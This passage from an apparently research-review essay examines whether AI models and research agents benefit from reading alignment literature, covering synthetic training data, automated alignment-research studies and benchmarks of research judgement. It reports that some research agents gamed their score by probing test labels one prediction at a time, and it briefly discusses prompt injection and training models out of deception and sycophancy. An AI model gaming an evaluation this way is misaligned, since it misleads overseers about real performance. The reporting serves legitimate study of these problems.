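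Training did better when the evidence was spread thinly over many examples. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance between "City 50337" and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food, although none of the statements named it. It did worse on all five tasks of this kind when it was given the examples in its context instead of being trained on them.

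The setup of that comparison favoured training. The context held at most 200 examples, the researchers didn't let the model reason in writing, and they had chosen the tasks to demonstrate learning from training. A current model could read all 5,000 distances and calculate the location. The ability is also unstable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), it broke down and recovered between successive stages of a single pretraining run.

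*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a theoretical result that helps explain when fine-tuning should work better than putting the text in context. If the whole text fits in the context window and the model retains it, fine-tuning can improve on context only to the extent that the model fails to use what it has read. Training can add more when the text is too long for the window, provided that the weights it adjusts have enough capacity to store the text. This suggests that a thirty-paper reading list should go in context, while training is more likely to be worthwhile for the whole field's literature.

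### When specialist text should enter training

Continued pretraining adds a subject at the end, but a developer who expects to need the subject could add it earlier. Baek and colleagues tested this with a one-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens. They drew up to 5% of the pretraining text from a 300-million-token collection of chemistry, written music or mathematical proofs, repeating the collection as often as necessary, and then fine-tuned the model on it.

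Early mixing reduced the final error by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. The music model matched the ordinary model's best result with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. For proofs, the one-billion-parameter model outperformed a model three times its size that was trained on proofs only during fine-tuning. Models trained with early mixing also retained more general knowledge. Mixing general text into fine-tuning instead did not produce the same benefit.

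The result changed for smaller collections. If a developer takes a fraction δ of T pretraining tokens from a collection of D tokens, the model goes through the collection

E = Tδ / D

times. With 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, early mixing helped in short pretraining runs but could do harm in runs of 120 billion tokens or more, because the model saw the same text too often. For the 30 million tokens, it was better to wait until the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining. For the 3 million, even that led to heavy overfitting.

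The alignment core of 2022 has about 14 million tokens, which puts it between those two collections in size, so late mixing would be the natural choice. But the percentages don't carry over to frontier models. Over 15 trillion tokens of training, making the core 1% of the text would mean repeating it more than 10,000 times. The gain might also be smaller than for music, because the gain shrank when general text already resembled the subject, and most alignment writing is ordinary English prose.

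### The synthetic text for a 14-million-token core

At EntiGraph's ratio of 350 to 1, the core would become 4.9 billion tokens, or about 3.7 billion words. The current dataset of 118 million tokens would become 41 billion.

Han and colleagues estimate the computation as 2MD + 6ND, where M is the size of the model that writes the text, N is the size of the model that trains on it and D is the number of synthetic tokens. With a 70-billion-parameter writer and an 8-billion-parameter student, writing the synthetic core and training on it would take about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. That is 130 hours on one H100 chip at its theoretical maximum speed, and several times as long in practice. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to reread the source before writing each text. Even so, the computation required would not stop a large developer. Training Llama 3's largest model on the synthetic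 core would take about 1/3,000 of the computation used to pretrain it.

The ratio of 350 is much less certain than the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues stopped at that ratio, when their model still did worse than retrieval. Larger models seem to need less synthetic text. From fitted curves, Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 1.7 billion parameters needs 813 synthetic tokens per original token to match retrieval, while one with 14 billion needs 102. At 102, the core would need only 1.4 billion synthetic tokens. But the core is more than ten times the size of QuALITY, and Lin and colleagues found that recall fell as the collection grew unless they changed the training. If the synthetic texts also had to relate ideas across papers, the number of possible pairs would grow with the square of the collection's size.

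The content also differs, since QuALITY consists mostly of self-contained stories and articles, with questions about their contents, while alignment papers contain arguments against one another's claims. A program that expands each paper separately would restate that paper's claims hundreds of times but leave out an objection in a forum comment outside the collection. If the writing model got a definition wrong, it could repeat the mistake in hundreds of fluent texts, and nobody could proofread 3.7 billion words to find it.

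## What research agents have done with alignment papers at hand

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents did alignment research. The agents did very well on problems with a clear score, but the studies provide little evidence about how much reading helped them. A few smaller experiments vary access to papers more directly.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small version of this problem, in which researchers train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this smaller problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. A student model with four billion parameters had to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred, using labels from a teacher with half a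 billion.

The researchers scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, C is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and S is the student's accuracy after training with only the weak teacher's help. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

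The 0.97 is probably too high. Agents could submit unlimited attempts and select whatever happened to do well on the test questions, and some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found, but the results on new tasks are better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was within the noise. They suspected this was because they had queried the model in a simple way.

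Wen and colleagues list no literature search among the agents' tools. The agents received prior work mostly as code, in working versions of methods that the researchers had tuned. The agents also used published techniques that were probably in Opus 4.6's training data. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, began with a known way to find a direction in a model's internal states that separates true statements from false ones.

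The study does offer some evidence about retrieval, though only from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale. They tried several ways for the agents to share findings, and searching a database by keyword worked less well than copying all the findings into each agent's own workspace. An agent that could browse came across results it would not have known to search for. Similarly, someone designing a test of the complaints assistant would struggle to find the essay on evolution because they would not know to search for it.

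### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents much more to read. It had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering users (sycophancy) and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks).

Each run began with four "librarian" agents, which searched the web and wrote a shared survey. One covered general safety training methods, another the particular failure, a third its causes and how to measure it, and the last recent related work. Each survey entry gave a method's main idea, when it should work, its training objective, and the steps and settings needed to reproduce it.

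Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, searched the web again, and chose a method. It wrote a short paper about it, with at least five references, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A monitoring agent rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

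Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For a benchmark with a top score of 1, the share of the safety gap that a method closed was

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which punishes uneven progress. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that fails to improve one benchmark gets nothing.

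Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues also tested each leading method on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The methods they selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the audits in which another model invented new situations.

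The claim that the methods preserved the models' general abilities is weaker. The check allowed drops of roughly 11 to 13 points when measurements were noisy, and instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures.

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas under the same rules from 28 people, who had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' method was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea, though they read the same literature in both cases.

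### What happened without the literature

In the August study, Chen and colleagues also repeated the sycophancy run with different parts of the system removed, including access to papers, and compared each version's best score over the first 150 methods.

| What the agents had | Safety gap closed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Survey, internet and shared results | 23.3 |
| Survey and internet, no shared results | 17.1 |
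| Survey written beforehand and shared results, no internet | 29.4 |
| Shared results only | 20.7 |

Chen and colleagues compare the last two rows and estimate that the survey added nearly nine points. The first row casts doubt on that estimate, because agents with both the survey and the internet did only 2.6 points better than agents with neither, and six points worse than agents with the survey alone. Each row is a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than the gaps in the table. The survey may well have helped, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

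It does show that the agents could make progress without reading the literature. They still had their test scores, one another's results and whatever Opus 4.8 had learned in training, which probably included the standard work on sycophancy from 2023. The comparison therefore measures what reading adds for a model that already knows much of the subject. No run removed the literature for the other nine failures, so the agents' successes on those can't be credited to reading.

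### Agents that read before they code

*Research-Driven Agents* (Kim, 2026) reports a case outside alignment where reading seemed to help. Kim's team at SkyPilot, a maker of cloud computing software, asked a coding agent to speed up llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. With only the program's code, the agent had shallow ideas. After reading papers and rival projects' code, it found five improvements in three hours, for $29. Text generation became 15% faster on one type of processor and 5% faster on another. But the other projects' code, rather than the papers, may have been what helped.

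Very short guidance from papers seems to do little. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), a research agent condensed papers on AI into three bullet points for coding agents. On optimisation problems and the game 2048, agents given this guidance scored slightly lower than agents without it, though the differences could easily be chance. Each version had ten runs, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The result fits the earlier tests on unfamiliar programming languages, in which working code helped weaker agents far more than written advice.

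Greater access to the literature can also make an agent look more capable than it is. *PACE* (2026) varied the literature available to an agent that develops mathematical proofs, keeping the model, tasks and scoring the same. The agent scored highest with the live web, where it might have found the published solutions. The main comparison therefore used a frozen collection of abstracts and excluded versions of papers that appeared after a cutoff date. Tests of agents on published alignment problems would need a similar rule.

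The available literature can also affect which problems agents choose. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes runs in which large groups of agents chose both their problems and their techniques from a collection they had assembled. If alignment agents do the same with a datastore that lacks forum posts, they may be less likely to choose problems that people discuss mainly on forums.

### Predicting which idea will work

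Research judgement includes guessing which ideas are worth testing, and researchers can score such guesses. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two ideas to a model, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and asked it which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and the answers from conference papers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

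They also built a search agent that looked for papers on similar ideas or on parts of the new idea. It retrieved only papers from before the cutoff, so it could not look up the answer.

| Test pairs | Who predicted | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | GPT-4.1 | 42.0 |
| 600 | GPT-4.1 with abstracts of retrieved papers | 38.8 |
| 600 | GPT-4.1 with summaries of the whole papers | 53.0 |
| 1,585 | GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 past pairs, with summaries | 77.0 |
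| 45 | Majority vote of five experts | 48.9 |
| 45 | The best expert on each topic | 60.0 |
| 45 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with summaries | 64.4 |

A model had to pick the right idea in both orders to be scored correct, so guessing at random each time would score 25%, and guessing once and keeping that choice when the order changed would score 50%. Some of the gain from whole-paper summaries may therefore come from more consistent answers. Abstracts made the model favour older ideas, perhaps because abstracts leave out the comparisons and ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) that reveal a method's weaknesses.

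Fine-tuning made the larger difference. Stronger models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing even with the same search agent. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got more than three quarters of the pairs right. The comparison with experts is less certain because it used only 45 pairs, of which the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts 22 (48.9%). On 33 unpublished ideas, the system was right 21 times, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

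Wen, Si and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned model without retrieval, but Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) later ran a similar test in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,600 pairs of ideas and gave it no papers. It chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The pairs came from public leaderboards, so the score isn't comparable with the one above, but a small model can evidently learn this skill without reading anything when it makes a prediction.

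In both experiments the models learned from published work, because the winners in the training pairs came from reported results. They learned from thousands of cases with known outcomes what they had not learned from a handful of relevant summaries. The strength of the model still mattered, since the same fine-tuning improved the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

Developers could build similar training pairs from alignment papers on jailbreaks or unlearning, which report benchmark results, though there would be fewer pairs than in machine learning as a whole. There is no comparable record of which threat models turned out to be right.

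### Ideas that stay close to the papers

Papers can also narrow the range of ideas a model generates. The largest test, *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), used models to generate 45,000 research ideas on 15 machine learning topics. The models received either no papers or the titles and abstracts of eight papers selected by one of five search methods.

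Ideas generated from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated without papers. But with four of the five search methods, ideas pooled from different sets of papers were 10.2% to 18.1% more varied than those generated without papers. Average quality and novelty changed little. Language models did most of the grading, and their quality scores agreed only weakly with those of three doctoral students on a sample of 20 ideas.

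To trace an idea to its sources, Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the text of the idea changed:

A_k = (1/T) Σ JS(π_j, π_j^(−k)), with the sum running over the T tokens of the idea

Here π_j gives the model's probabilities for token j with all eight papers in its input, and π_j^(−k) gives them without paper k. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The researchers calculated this separately for an idea's motivation, central proposal, approach and plan for testing. In 79.3% of ideas, just one or two papers had the most influence on all four parts. Whichever paper came first accounted for 21.7% to 34.5% of the influence, even when the researchers shuffled the papers, compared with an equal share of 12.5%.

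The agents in Anthropic's August study similarly narrowed their search. They trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers in 98% of their methods against sycophancy, following a 2023 paper. They used preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, in 95% of their methods against power seeking. But on two failures, the agents switched methods when another scored better. Chen and colleagues also gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, but the extra variety disappeared after about 20 methods.

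People can follow the literature as closely as agents do. The best human idea and the best agent method against deception both involved training the model to answer under pressure as it would when asked plainly. Both came with a citation to the same earlier paper, though the agent got its title wrong.

Converging on a known method is reasonable if the method works. To see what might be lost by doing so, Chen and colleagues ran two further searches in which another model rejected proposals it found unsurprising. The winning methods were much more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the audits with new situations, the novel method was far safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A team that can do several runs could give each one different papers and require novelty in some of the runs.

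### Conceptual alignment research

All the work so far had a score. Much conceptual research has none, so researchers test whether models can judge or reconstruct arguments instead. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three such tests:

- LMCA contains 560 short texts that take a position on decision theory, philosophy or AI risk, with 1,461 arguments against them. A model rates the arguments, and its score is the correlation with expert ratings, multiplied by 100. The researchers expect a perfect judge to score about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy.
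- DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. They concern cases where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where it deals with near copies of itself.
- ACCoRD checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model should never think that A and B together are more probable than A alone.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest combined score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench questions correctly, compared with 40% for guessing.

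The DTBench result is encouraging about small literatures. Models have almost mastered its questions, even though few people write about agents that deal with copies of themselves and most of the questions were new. But these questions each have one right answer. Rating contested arguments is closer to what conceptual researchers do, and the best models were still well below the ceiling on LMCA, which tests this.

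Cooper and colleagues report no comparison between models that had relevant papers in context and models that did not. The closest comparison comes from moral philosophy. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles. They gave models the premises of each argument, with or without the source passage, and asked for the conclusion.

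Removing the passage hardly lowered scores and often raised them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 score (out of 1) rose by 0.13 to 0.27, and GPT-5.1's rose from 0.544 to 0.679 in one version of the task. Kierans and colleagues think the models had already learned these classic arguments, and that the passages led them to list extra claims, which lowered their scores. The question also included the premises with or without the passage. A forum post from last month is different because the model can't have learned its argument in training. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on recent alignment posts, though it would take fairly little effort.

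### The dispute over research judgement

People who doubt that reading can supply judgement can cite Carlsmith's worry that examples and expert feedback are scarce. Cooper and colleagues see the same scarcity in questions that only argument can settle. As a partial remedy, Wen and colleagues suggest training later agents on the logs of earlier ones, because the logs record the failed attempts that papers omit.

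Some evidence supports the doubters. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six recent models seven new papers on language processing, along with their code. Agents based on these models searched the literature, proposed five cheap experiments per paper, forecast whether each would pass a threshold, and ranked them. Other agents then ran the experiments. Three model judges and two novelty checkers rated 194 of the 415 proposals as sound, valuable and new. But 44% of all proposals matched obvious next steps that models had listed from the paper alone.

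Kanke also asked a fresh copy of each model to make the same forecasts from just the paper and the five proposals. The agents had searched the literature and read the code, but their forecasts were not measurably more accurate than the fresh copies'. The agents' top choices matched the judges' favourite experiment more often than a random pick would, but there was no evidence that they matched it more often than the experiment each agent had written down first. With only seven papers, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

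*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* gave models the main claim of an alignment paper and up to 64 attempts to propose the experiments that its authors went on to run. Between them, seven models found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. Five of the second paper's experiments concerned inoculation prompting, which means training a model on bad behaviour while telling it to behave badly, so that it is less likely to do so unasked. Revealing one of these five did not help the models much with the rest. The models were not given earlier papers on the technique, so the test does not show whether reading them would have helped.

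One commenter on that test thought that four papers and so few samples were too little evidence, and that some papers could justifiably have gone in many directions. A model that misses a paper's actual experiments may have proposed equally good ones.

The opposite view is that general reasoning and reading may be enough. The models Cooper and colleagues tested have improved steadily at conceptual questions as they have become more capable overall. In Anthropic's August study, directions from experienced researchers made no difference to the results. Anthropic also suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of taste, since an agent can try both the ideas a good researcher would have chosen and those they would have dismissed.

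That last argument depends on having a reliable score, and a poor one can make the extra experiments useless. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document take over a model. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other. Someone had to know that one benchmark was not enough. For a question such as whether a new model is safe to release, there may be no second benchmark to reveal the mistake and no chance to try again.

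The two views are easier to reconcile if the feedback can go into the context window. Cooper and colleagues did this to grade new arguments. They gave a model their rubric and the existing arguments against the same text, along with the expert ratings of those arguments. They found the model's grades fairly accurate, but don't say how well it would have done without the rated examples. If such examples help, a datastore of reviews, ratings and failed experiments could help a research agent more than additional papers would. Building one would take a lot of expert time, though. A single researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in LMCA.
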